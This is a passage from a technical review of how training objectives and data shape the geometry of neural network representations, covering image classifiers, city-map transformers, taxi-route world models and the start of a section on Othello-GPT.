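The same ResNet-34 can be trained on CIFAR-10 without class labels. The Barlow Twins method trains the network to produce the same features for two altered copies of each photograph, for example cropped or recoloured ones, while keeping different features uncorrelated. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to the features, which reached 70 per cent accuracy on test images. Magnification peaked near this classifier's boundaries, although the network had been trained without labels.

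SimCLR, another method that works without labels, also brings copies of the same image together, but it pushes different images apart and scales every representation to length 1. The main text of the 2023 paper reports no clear pattern of expansion for SimCLR, while the appendix describes magnification as dipping at the boundaries, the opposite of the prediction.

The authors suspect that the scaling is the cause, because it puts all representations on a sphere, where straight-line distance may be the wrong measure. For example, suppose that blending two images moves the unscaled representation from (1,0) to (0,1) in a straight line at constant speed. Before scaling, there is no extra stretching halfway. After scaling to length 1, the same path follows a quarter of a circle, and the representation moves twice as fast halfway as at the ends, so the peak appears only when stretching is measured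 after scaling.

These results make it harder to call the ridge purpose-driven. Replacing the labels with the Barlow Twins objective left the pattern much the same, so its cause is not specific to training on labels. One plausible cause is that photographs of horses resemble one another more than they resemble photographs of frogs. An objective that groups similar images would then form clusters, with rapid change between them, and a classifier fitted later would put its boundary in those gaps. Switching to SimCLR did alter the pattern, but that may be an artefact of the distance measure. The networks also differed in more than the objective, including in how training altered the photographs, so the comparisons are loose.

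A cleaner experiment would train two networks on the same photographs with different labels, for instance one to separate animals from vehicles and the other to separate dark pictures from bright ones. If the objective causes the ridge, the ridge should move with the decision boundary.

### Moving the boundary

Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, did the mathematical equivalent with much simpler inputs. Each input is a pair of angles, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, which the network receives as points on two circles. A cut divides each circle into halves, and the network has to compute a logical function of which half each angle lies in. For AND, the answer is yes only if both angles lie in the first half of their circles. The angles themselves are the reference description.

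For a linear network with the cuts at 0 and 180 degrees, they worked out how training proceeds. A wide hidden layer starts with uniform stretching and ends with a metric of approximately

$$g \approx \frac{a^2}{2}\,u\,u^{\top}, \qquad u = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta_1 \\ \cos\theta_2 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $a$ grows during training. The stretch along $\theta_1$ is proportional to $|\cos\theta_1|$. That is largest at the cuts and falls to zero at 90 and 270 degrees, in the middle of each half. If the cuts sit at another angle, the same solution holds after a rotation, so the stretching moves with them. Only the required answer changes, so this distortion is purpose-driven.

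The magnification factor alone would not have shown this. The linear network stores only a single combination of the two angles, so the determinant of this $g$ is zero for every pair of angles. Brandon and colleagues looked instead at the separate entries of $g$ and its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, which adds up the stretching in each direction.

Nonlinear networks also stretched space near the boundaries and compressed it away from them, but different layers followed different boundaries. In both the AND and OR tasks, the hidden layer stretched space along the cuts in each circle, which the two tasks share, while the output layer stretched it along the boundary of the final answer. The hidden layer's metric therefore shows which distinctions the network draws between inputs, but it may not show how the network then uses them.

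These networks also merge states in a way that no local measure can detect. With the cuts at 0 and 180 degrees, the trained network keeps the sine of each angle but almost none of the cosine. Angles of 45 and 135 degrees have the same sine, so they receive almost the same representation, even though the network stretches space considerably around each of them. Measuring the distance between their representations would reveal the merging.

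The objective doesn't determine the geometry by itself, either. Brandon and colleagues trained networks on the same task and data, but started some with small random weights and others with large ones. The networks that started with small weights learned to ignore the irrelevant inputs and gave correct answers in a region left out of training. Those that started with large weights kept a mostly random arrangement of the inputs and failed in that region.

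### The choice of distance and the cost of computing it

Stretching compares distance in the representation with distance in the input, so it depends on how we measure both. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues measured input distance in pixels, which differs from distance between states of the world. Suppose the car's camera images change ten times as much per metre near the junction as elsewhere, because of signs and crossing traffic. A representation that followed the pixels evenly would look stretched at the junction if we measured input distance in metres, but not if we measured it in pixels. The shape of the input also affects what a network learns. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) points out that if the same circle of inputs reaches a network in a different shape, the network must perform a different computation to give the same answers.

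For photographs, the evidence is limited to lines and triangles in a 3,072-dimensional space, and most points on them don't look like real photographs. Measuring the magnification at a single image in the larger ResNet-50 required more than 80 gigabytes of memory, which was more than any publicly available graphics processor had at the time. Zavatone-Veth, Rubinfien and Pehlevan reported in a 2022 workshop paper, *Training shapes the curvature of shallow neural network representations*, that training also reduces curvature along decision boundaries. They later found that numerical errors had made their curvature calculations unreliable, and they published corrected plots, whose patterns are harder to interpret. The errors did not affect the magnification results.

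### Vision transformers and language models

Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, applied the pullback metric to much larger image models. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each one with a list of numbers. In a typical model these lists contain almost 200,000 numbers in total, so $g$ would have about 40 billion entries. Bond and colleagues estimated the main directions of $g$ without building it, by multiplying $J$ and its transpose by chosen vectors, about 140 times each.

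Their $J$, however, measures how the final output, such as a depth estimate, responds to changes in the internal features, whereas the 2023 experiments measured how the features respond to changes in the image. It can therefore show which differences the rest of the network uses, as an intervention does, but not whether training stretched the features. In one depth model, 20 directions accounted for about 96 per cent of the output's sensitivity. For the image summary produced by the general-purpose model DINOv2, 20 directions accounted for only 33 per cent.

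Bond and colleagues also checked how much their results depend on the choice of distance. For a network that estimates camera position, they replaced ordinary distance in the output with a distance that handles rotations correctly. The ranking of patches by importance barely changed (correlation 0.995), so the problem suspected in SimCLR does not arise in every network.

The evidence about learned stretching in language models is still indirect. In *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026) passed the language model BERT's internal activity for each word or word piece through a separate small network, the encoder. They computed a metric from the encoder's Jacobian and used it to classify sentences, for example as grammatical or not. This worked better than averaging BERT's activity on three of four datasets. But an encoder with random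 weights already gave an improvement, and training it added only about 2 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. Most of the benefit therefore came from how they combined the metrics, and little of it is evidence about what BERT learned. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) also relies on an added encoder, which it uses to find natural paths through a language model's activity for changing the model's behaviour.

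In both cases, $g$ depends on the added encoder as well as the language model. Measuring a language model directly would also be difficult, because text can't change gradually from "horse" to "frog". A researcher could make small changes to the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, but most of the altered lists would not correspond to any word, just as a blend of two photographs doesn't show a real animal.

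## One set of cities learned through seven tasks

Park's experiment tests the counterfactual much more strictly than the image classifiers did. Its world is a list of 5,075 real cities, each with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Seven geometric tasks turn that list into seven sets of training examples. The cities, network design and number of training steps stay fixed while the task changes.

### Seven questions about the same map

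Park places the cities on a flat map by multiplying their longitude and latitude by ten and rounding to whole numbers. Each city has a random label, and the network never receives coordinates. It reads lines of text such as `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`, one character at a time, and learns to predict the next character.

On this map Madrid is at (−37, 404) and Berlin at (134, 525), so the distance between them is

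$$\sqrt{(134+37)^2+(525-404)^2}=\sqrt{171^2+121^2}\approx 209.$$

If Madrid's label is `c_1234` and Berlin's is `c_5678`, the training line reads `dist(c_1234,c_5678)=209`. This line places Berlin somewhere on a circle around Madrid, and the network has to combine many lines about many cities to locate it. Each task has a million training lines. For distance, these cover less than 8 per cent of the 12.9 million possible pairs of cities, so the network can't answer most questions from memory.

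The table gives an example of each task, with Rome at (125, 419) and Munich at (116, 481). The third column lists ways to change the whole map without changing any answer, and the last column describes the representation each task produced.

| Task | Example | Changes that leave every answer the same | Learned shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Madrid to Berlin: 209 | Shifting, turning, mirroring | Threads |
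| Perimeter | Madrid, Berlin, Rome: 479 | Shifting, turning, mirroring | Often a surface |
| Angle | At Madrid, between Berlin and Rome: 30° | Shifting, turning, mirroring, enlarging | Surface |
| Triangle area | Madrid, Berlin, Rome: about 8,500 | As for distance, plus stretching one way and shrinking the other to match | Arcs |
| Compass | From Madrid to Berlin: NE | Shifting, enlarging | Fragments |
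| Inside | Is Munich inside the triangle Madrid–Berlin–Rome? TRUE | Any even stretching, turning or slanting | Diffuse cloud |
| Crossing | Does the line Madrid–Berlin cross the line Rome–Munich? FALSE | Any even stretching, turning or slanting | None (training failed) |

A linear probe can undo every change in the third column, so the decoded map would look right whichever version the network had learned. Distance and perimeter allow the same changes, but distance produced threads and perimeter often produced a surface. The shape must therefore also depend on something outside that column, perhaps on how the network computes the answer.

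### What each method revealed

The network is a small six-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. To get a representation of each city, Park recorded the fifth layer's activity at the last digit of the city's label and at the character after it, which gave 256 numbers per city.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which these numbers vary most from city to city. Plotting the cities along the two or three strongest directions revealed the threads, fragments and other shapes. PCA doesn't use the cities' geographic coordinates, so it shows the largest differences between cities whether or not they relate to geography.

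Linear probes made the networks look much more alike. For all six tasks that trained successfully, the probes eventually recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ close to 1, where $R^2$ is the share of the variance that the probe explains. Some reconstructions were cleaner than others, with angle among the best. But when Park rotated the plots away from the directions that the probe used, the representations looked very different. Someone who had only the probe scores could have concluded that the six networks had learned nearly the same map.

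CKA, the similarity score introduced earlier, detected the differences, but only the plots showed what they looked like. The score fell as low as 0.48 between networks trained on different single tasks, and the distance network was the least similar to the others at every layer tested.

All six networks kept the coordinates, so the task mostly rescaled the map and added other differences between cities. All seven networks had the same objective in the narrow sense, which was to predict the next character. The task determined which characters came after the equals sign, and therefore what the network had to compute to predict them.

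Park trained three networks per task, each from different random starting weights. The broad shapes recurred, but CKA varied so much from run to run that a moderate difference, such as that between the angle and inside networks, could be partly due to chance. The evidence that the task caused the difference is strongest for distance, whose networks consistently differed from the others.

Cities also appear more often in some tasks than in others. A distance question includes two cities and an angle question includes three, so a typical city appears in about 390 distance examples and 590 angle examples. This difference seems unlikely to explain threads.

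Cities whose labels start with 0 formed separate clusters, a distortion unrelated to geography. Park left these cities out of the analysis. The suspected reason for the clusters is that numerical answers never start with 0, so the network can use a leading 0 to identify a label.

### Two tasks bring the maps together

Park then trained networks on two or three tasks at once and compared pairs of networks that had no task in common. One network might learn distance and triangle area while the other learned inside and perimeter. The average CKA between these pairs rose to about 0.85 in the last three layers. A third task added little there, though it still raised CKA in layer 3. Training on two tasks also reduced the effect of chance, since networks trained on the same two tasks from different starting weights had a CKA of at least 0.89.

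The network could not learn the crossing task when trained on it alone, but it could when trained on any other task as well. When one network learned all seven tasks, a PCA plot of its activity looked like a world map. The map was visible without training a probe on the true coordinates.

Park attributes the convergence to the variety of tasks. Every network processed 42 million lines in total, but a network with one task went through a million different lines 42 times, while a network with two tasks went through two million 21 times. A control network trained on two million distance questions would show whether the extra examples contributed.

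### The case against lasting distortion

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, the distortions from any one task should fade as networks become more general.

Huh and colleagues' main reason is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. In the table of city tasks, compass answers don't determine the size of the map and distance answers don't determine which way is north, so a network that must answer both kinds of question needs both facts. Only the position of the whole map is then left undetermined. Huh and colleagues add that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation and that deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities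 further. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) gives theoretical support for the argument about tasks, provided that the tasks together cover all the dimensions of the underlying data.

Huh and colleagues measured agreement between networks by comparing nearest neighbours. For each input, they listed the inputs that each network represents most similarly, then counted how many the two lists shared. Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with image networks, tested on pictures and their captions. But this agreement reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also acknowledge that networks built for one narrow purpose might not converge, because a shortcut may work better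 for that purpose.

Even full convergence wouldn't guarantee an undistorted map. For one family of training methods in an idealized world, Huh and colleagues derive the representation on which networks should converge:

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}.$$

The left side is the similarity between the representations of two observations, $a$ and $b$. The fraction on the right is how often they occur together divided by how often they would by chance, and its logarithm is their pointwise mutual information. Such a representation is a statistical model of the world, but its distances reflect how often things occur together, so they can differ from distances in kilometres. Two networks could agree perfectly because they share the same distortion.

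Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is that having more values in each representation can raise the score. If two networks each produced 1,000 unrelated random numbers for each of 1,000 inputs, their CKA would be about 0.5. Another is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which tends to be higher when there are more layers to try.

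To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one network's inputs so that they no longer matched the other's, and measured how high the scores went by chance. After this correction, most of the convergence in measures such as CKA disappeared. Different networks still placed the same inputs near each other, but the distances between those inputs did not match.

A representation can preserve each point's nearest neighbours and still be heavily distorted. Suppose we test positions every 0.1 units on the road from 0 to 10. Each position has the same two nearest neighbours in $z=\tanh(x-5)$ as on the road, so the neighbour score is a perfect 1, yet $z$ strongly compresses both ends of the road. So even if all large networks come to share neighbourhoods, their objectives could still stretch and shrink the space in different ways.

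Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting for the best match over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so convergence in overall geometry remains an open question. They also find that the training procedure and objective affect which kinds of agreement recur reliably across runs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had a higher CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which suggests that similar designs account for some of the resemblance.

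Park's convergence result holds up against most of these objections. With 256 numbers per city and over 4,000 cities, chance would produce a CKA of roughly 0.05 at most, and the comparisons use fixed layers instead of choosing the best-matching ones. The networks trained on one task had the same design as those trained on two, so a shared design can't explain why their scores were lower. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can agree on one set of inputs and differ on others. This objection is harder to answer because all the comparisons between city networks used cities from training.

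### A hundred invented cities

Park invented 100 new cities, together called Atlantis, and placed them in the Atlantic, around 35°N and 35°W. Park then took the network that had learned all seven tasks and trained it further (fine-tuning) on 100,000 questions about these cities, all from a single task. The fine-tuning data also included some of the original training lines so that the network wouldn't forget the old cities. If all seven tasks use one shared map, learning where Atlantis is through one task should help with the other six.

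The success score runs from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (doing as well on Atlantis as on ordinary cities). For numerical answers, the scale is logarithmic. If the average error is 10 on ordinary cities and starts at 1,000 on Atlantis, reducing the Atlantis error to 100 scores 0.5.

After training on angle questions, the network did much better on every kind of question about Atlantis. After training on distance questions, it could answer distance questions about Atlantis but did no better on the other tasks. Park expected a network trained on two tasks to do at least as well as one trained on only the better of the two, but the combinations that included distance did worse.

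The network's internal activity showed a similar split. Park trained a probe on ordinary cities and applied it to Atlantis. The error in the decoded positions was nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning included distance questions as when it didn't. A network that had Atlantis in its training data from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so the location didn't cause the error. The problem also occurred in a network with about four times as many weights, which suggests the original wasn't simply too small.

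This is why Park suspects that a map that looks whole has hidden differences. PCA showed a recognizable world map in the original network, and a probe recovered accurate coordinates, but neither method shows whether the network uses only that map to answer distance questions. If it also uses other parts of its activity, training on distance could store the new cities there and leave the map unchanged. In a summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, Park compares this to putting the cities in a disconnected corner.

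The explanation is plausible but unproven, and Park describes the evidence as correlational. The paper's general claim is that tasks which produce unusual representations when learned alone will later interfere with new knowledge. Across pairs of tasks, the CKA between single-task networks partly predicted how well learning about Atlantis transferred. But only the distance task produced such unusual representations, so the claim about harm rests on one task. An experimenter could test the explanation more directly by moving a city's representation along the directions of the map. If the network's distance answers didn't change accordingly, the network would have to be computing distance from something else.

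### Maps inside language models

Language models learn about cities from ordinary text, where no one controls the tasks. Much of the current interest in their maps goes back to *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark gave the names of 39,585 places to Llama-2, a family of models Meta released that year, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activity at the end of each name. For the largest model, the $R^2$ was 0.91, but it was only 0.36 for places within New York City.

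Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe could score well even if the model had no map and stored only which country each place is in. Because the probe learns from true coordinates, it could put every French town at the centre of France and every Brazilian town at the centre of Brazil. To test this, they withheld one country at a time from the probe's training. The average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where random guessing gives 0.5. The probe generally placed a withheld country in the right direction but not the right position, which they considered weak evidence for a real map.

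Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that a predictor given only a city's country would have an $R^2$ of 0.96, which is higher than any Llama-2 probe's. Most of the variation in position is between countries, as it was between the two halves of the road, so a high $R^2$ is little evidence that a model can tell Lille from Marseille.

In the smallest Llama-2 model, a probe for the whole world predicted latitudes that had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true latitudes within countries. When Barenholtz removed everything in the model's activity that a linear function of the country could predict, and trained a new probe on the remainder, the correlation rose to 0.55, so the first probe had missed some of the local detail.

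Barenholtz also asked how much of the map is present in static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that each summarize which other words a word tends to appear with. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for specific Wikipedia entries, which avoid confusing places with similar names, reached 0.79. The smallest Llama-2 model reached about 0.9 on the same places, with a typical error of 760 km instead of 2,450 km. An untrained network provides another baseline. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a network with random weights gave an $R^2$ of about 0.5 for street locations in Manhattan, compared with 0.988 after training on routes.

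When Barenholtz withheld whole continents, every representation gave worse predictions than guessing the continent's average position. A linear probe can fail this way even on a coherent map, if the map is curved. For example, a linear probe trained only on road positions 4 to 6 would give a position of about 3.8 for a car at 0, although $z$ contains the car's exact position. The choice of coordinates also matters. Longitudes 179°E and 179°W are close together on the globe but at opposite ends of the scale. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) finds signs that one model represents longitude as a circle, which would show up as error in an ordinary linear probe.

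As to what gives these maps their shape, the best-developed answer is the statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the idea that two place names appear together more often when the places are close. They assume that the strength of this association depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between the places, and call the relationship $C(\Delta)$. For word vectors with enough numbers per word, their theory implies that

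$$\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2 = 2\,\big(C(0)-C(\Delta)\big),$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the vectors of the two names. Suppose that $C(\Delta)=e^{-\Delta/1000}$, with distance in kilometres. Two towns 100 km apart would then be 0.44 apart in the representation, and two towns 10,000 km apart would be 1.41 apart. A hundredfold difference in real distance shrinks to about threefold. The pattern of text alone would produce this rescaling, without any task that made short distances more important.

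Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions for 48 American states with word vectors and with the internal activity of a large language model, and the broadest patterns agreed well. They also found that such geometry is hard to disrupt. In word vectors, the months of the year form a circle, which stayed largely intact when they removed the statistics on which months appear together. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. Other words can carry information about location in a similar way. In Barenholtz's data, the names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western places were closer to the names of American universities.

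Karkada and colleagues conclude that the geometry depends largely on principles that don't vary with the task or the design of the network. But the methods they compare mostly learn from patterns in ordinary text, so the comparison can't show how a very different objective would change the same map. Park's networks suggest that the objective could matter. Their training questions combine cities at random, so Madrid appears with Berlin no more often than with Sydney, and the networks couldn't learn where cities are from which ones appear together. They had to learn the map from the answers, and its shape changed with the type of question.

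## Street maps inferred from taxi routes

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan would recover the street map. Each route gives a start, a destination and a list of turns, but no coordinates. The reference description is the true map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, each labelled with one of eight compass directions.

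Vafa and colleagues took start and end points from records of real taxi rides in early 2014 and filled in the turns using the shortest path between each pair. For a second training set, they added random delays to every street to imitate traffic and recomputed the paths under 50 versions of the delays. A third set used no taxi records and consisted of random walks of up to 100 moves, each with its end point listed as the destination. Every network was trained to predict the next token, which was nearly always the next turn.

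### Two tests on four intersections

Checking that each predicted turn is legal is a weak test of whether a model has learned the street map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns with 1,000 spaces each. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

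Their own tests use the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which applies to systems with finitely many states in which each move leads to exactly one next state. Two routes that reach the same state allow exactly the same continuations, but if they reach different states, at least one continuation, possibly several moves long, is allowed after one route and not the other.

Take a square with intersections A (top left), B (top right), C (bottom right) and D (bottom left). Two-way streets join A to B, B to C, and C to D, but no street joins A to D.

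| Taxi at | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| A | East to B |
| B | West to A, south to C |
| C | North to B, west to D |
| D | East to C |

The compression test compares two routes to the same place. One taxi starts at B and drives south to C, while another starts at D and drives east to C. Both can go north or west from there. Suppose a network has learned from routes that never double back. After the first route it predicts only west, and after the second only north. Each prediction is legal, but the network fails the compression test because it treats the same intersection as two different places.

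The distinction test compares different places. Taxis at A and D both have to go east, so one move can't separate them. East then south is legal from A but not from D. So is east, west, east, south. These are the only two continuations of up to five moves that are legal from A, illegal from D, and legal from both until the last move. Call this set $M$, and let $L(s)$ be the set of continuations that the network accepts after route $s$. Then

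$$\text{recall} = \frac{|M \cap (L(s_1)\setminus L(s_2))|}{|M|}.$$

A network that merged A and D would accept the same continuations after both, so its recall would be 0. The network that never doubles back would accept only the first of the two, so its recall would be 1/2. Precision, conversely, is the share of differences in the network's predictions that correspond to real differences between the places.

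For the Manhattan routes, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. A network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every move a probability above 1 per cent. To test compression, Vafa and colleagues generated two random routes of equal length to the same state and sampled 30 continuations from the network after the first route. The pair passed only if the network accepted all 30 after the second route.

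### Good routes from inconsistent predictions

The networks were good at the task they had trained on. For new pairs of start and destination, the shortest-path network produced the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time. The table gives Vafa and colleagues' other results. For the last two rows, they replaced some of the network's moves with the legal move it assigned the lowest probability, always leaving a route to the destination.

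| | Shortest paths | Perturbed shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Weights in the network | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Predicted turn is legal (rounded) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe reads current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
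| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with 1% of moves replaced | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| Valid routes with 75% of moves replaced | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The networks score almost the same on the first two measures, and their probe scores are well above the 10 per cent for an untrained network. They differ more on the new tests and the detours. Even the random-walk network failed the compression test about half the time, although it scored 100 per cent when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next move.

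The scores depend on the threshold for accepting a move. At a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk network's compression rises to 0.99, but its distinction recall falls to 0.11 because it accepts too many illegal moves. A threshold of one in ten thousand suits this network best, giving 0.79 for compression and at least 0.97 on both distinction measures. At that threshold, the other two networks still score below 0.4 on all three measures.

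### Drawing the map

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map on which each network's routes would be legal. They collected routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections and started with a map of all the real intersections but no streets. An algorithm followed each route and added the real streets that matched its moves. When no real street matched a move, the algorithm invented one to a nearby intersection, choosing the street that let the route continue longest. In the main version, an intersection could have at most four outgoing streets, and no street could be longer than half a mile.

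The drawing for the random-walk network contained streets labelled north-west that ran east and streets that passed over others like flyovers. To check whether occasional slips could explain this, Vafa and colleagues took routes from the true map and mislabelled random moves, so that the share of faulty routes matched the network's. The drawing made from these routes was much closer to Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random slips.

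The algorithm can represent an error only as a false street, so it draws a wrong map even when the network has the right map but loses track of the taxi. A false street can also prevent the algorithm from adding a real one later. About 20 per cent of the random-walk network's routes were invalid, but the algorithm failed to fit 31 per cent of all its routes. The drawing shows that no sensible street map fits all the routes, but neither it nor the two test scores can locate the fault inside the network.

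### A faithful map with an unreliable position

*World Modeling in Transformers* examines the internal activity of the same random-walk network and reaches a different conclusion. The researchers averaged the network's activity over many visits to each intersection, then identified the taxi's position by finding the average closest to the current activity. This was correct at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections. Separate probes predicted which intersection each legal move would lead to, with 89 per cent accuracy at intersections outside their training data.

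An intervention showed that the network uses these representations. The researchers subtracted the pattern for the taxi's actual intersection and added the pattern for an intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It chose that move in only 8 per cent of trials when the researchers used the pattern for a random intersection instead, and never when they made no change.

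The network makes mistakes because its patterns for more than 4,500 intersections overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may choose a move that is legal only there. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and has 20 or more left. Such situations make up 0.1 per cent of ordinary routes but account for 57 per cent of the failures on the longer test routes.

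Adding the pattern for the correct position after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate under detours from 63 to 72 per cent. So difficulty keeping track of position explained part of the problem, but much of it remained.

A low compression score is also hard to interpret, because it may come from errors later in a long continuation even when the network starts from the right place. In 94 pairs that failed, the researchers could read the correct intersection from the network's activity at the end of both routes. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, but they could still read the position almost every time.

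The network's map is still distorted. For 91 per cent of intersections, the pattern was closest to the average for intersections with the same set of legal moves. On the small square, this would put A close to D, although they are at different corners. Confusing them does no immediate harm, since both taxis must go east, but the next move may then be illegal. (The inductive bias probe, covered in the next section, detects similar grouping in other networks.)

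The networks trained on shortest paths differed internally from the random-walk network. Probes for the next intersection were right only 24 per cent of the time for shortest paths and 12 per cent for perturbed ones, and the averaging method read only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections reliably. The position could still be present when the averaging method missed it. In a separate comparison on the shortest-path network, a linear probe was right 92 per cent of the time and the averaging method only 54 per cent. Both networks also represented the direction to the destination, and when the researchers changed the represented direction, the taxi followed the new one almost as closely as in the random-walk network.

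### Purpose or coverage

The random walks contain about 39 times as many tokens as the shortest paths, and the network trained on them is about 17 times larger. Comparing these two networks therefore can't establish that training on efficient routes makes a network learn direction but neglect the streets. The perturbed paths provide a better comparison. The network trained on them was as large as the random-walk network and processed more tokens in total, because it went through its data five times instead of once. It still did far worse on both tests, so neither size nor the amount of training is enough to explain the difference.

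Gaps in the shortest-path data could explain why the model handles detours badly. A shortest path never includes a street that is longer than the best route around it. Few of the streets that do appear can be very rare, because the data contain about 11,000 moves per street on average. The more serious gap is that shortest paths contain no loops, wrong turns or recoveries from them, and a detour puts the taxi in just such a situation.

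Training on shortest paths could also lower the scores directly. A perfect predictor of shortest paths gives almost no probability to legal moves that waste time, so it would do badly on the distinction test even if it had a perfect map, just as the network that never doubles back scores 1/2 on the small square. This explains low compression scores less well, because both routes in a pair have the same destination and therefore the same best way to finish. But the test uses random routes to reach the shared intersection, and most of them look nothing like the shortest paths in training, which could also lower the scores.

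The closest test so far comes from Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They fine-tuned a language model separately on equal numbers of three kinds of plan for rearranging blocks: optimal plans, random walks, and random walks that never returned to an earlier state. The model ranked every legal move above every illegal one 9 per cent of the time after training on optimal plans, 80 per cent after ordinary random walks, and 36 per cent after random walks without returns.

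Emami and colleagues conclude that broader coverage gives a more accurate world model, but the walks without returns, which were designed to cover more states, led to a much lower score than ordinary random walks. As the researchers also suggest, this is probably because removing returns taught the model to avoid some legal moves. Linear probes could identify the legal moves almost perfectly in all three models, so the models still represented the rule, and much of the difference lay in what they predicted. The ranking also reversed on a harder task, which used six blocks instead of the three to five in training. The model trained on ordinary random walks never reached the goal, while the other two reached it more than half the time.

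Coverage also matters in other settings, even when the data's purpose stays the same. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) reports on a model of a small maze trained on expert behaviour. With 150 examples, the model predicted what the expert would do regardless of the action it was given, but with 300,000 such examples it responded correctly to nearly every action. In *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), robot models trained on the same expert demonstrations predicted better when their additional practice runs covered a wider range of behaviour.

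The objective can also matter when coverage is fixed. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the Manhattan random walks with different objectives. Ordinary next-token prediction gave a compression score of 0.65. Also requiring the network to predict its own next internal state raised the score to 0.71, while one method of predicting several tokens ahead lowered it to 0.32. When *World Modeling in Transformers* retested the first two networks, their compression scores differed by only 0.03, but probes for the next intersection scored 82 per cent on the first and 95 per cent on the second. That improvement makes sense because the streets determine which intersection comes next. But none of these objectives corresponds to a purpose such as reaching a destination quickly.

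An experimenter could separate purpose from coverage by training four networks of the same size on equal numbers of partial routes. Two would receive shortest paths and two wandering routes, and training would count only the error on the next move. Within each pair, one network would predict the best move towards the destination and the other a random legal move. The two networks in a pair would then have the same coverage and differ only in purpose.

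*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) uses part of this design on grids of 16 places. One network learned to continue random walks. Another received a random walk and had to produce the shortest route between two places, and its training counted only the errors on that route. The comparison isn't exact, because the second network had already trained on a different kind of walk and received shorter random walks than the first.

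In the Manhattan version, the experimenter would have to use probes and interventions to compare the networks' internal maps, because the answers each network is trained to give would affect which moves it accepts. If the two networks given wandering routes represented the streets equally well, and both did better than the two given shortest paths, the cause would be coverage. If, for each kind of route, the network that had to predict the best move represented the streets worse than the other, the cause would be purpose.

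## Othello boards and planetary orbits in next-token predictors

The random-walk network's activity at a Manhattan intersection was usually closest to the average for intersections with the same legal moves. Researchers have looked for similar grouping in networks trained on Othello, a board game in which a simple program can work out the whole position from the list of moves. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs change colour, and the player with more discs at the end wins.

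### A board recovered from move lists

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello games. Each token names the square where a player put a disc, so the network receives neither the disc colours nor the layout of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of positions. Memorized games can't explain this result, because the figure rose only to 0.02 per cent when the training games left out one of the four possible first moves, and so a quarter of all possible games.

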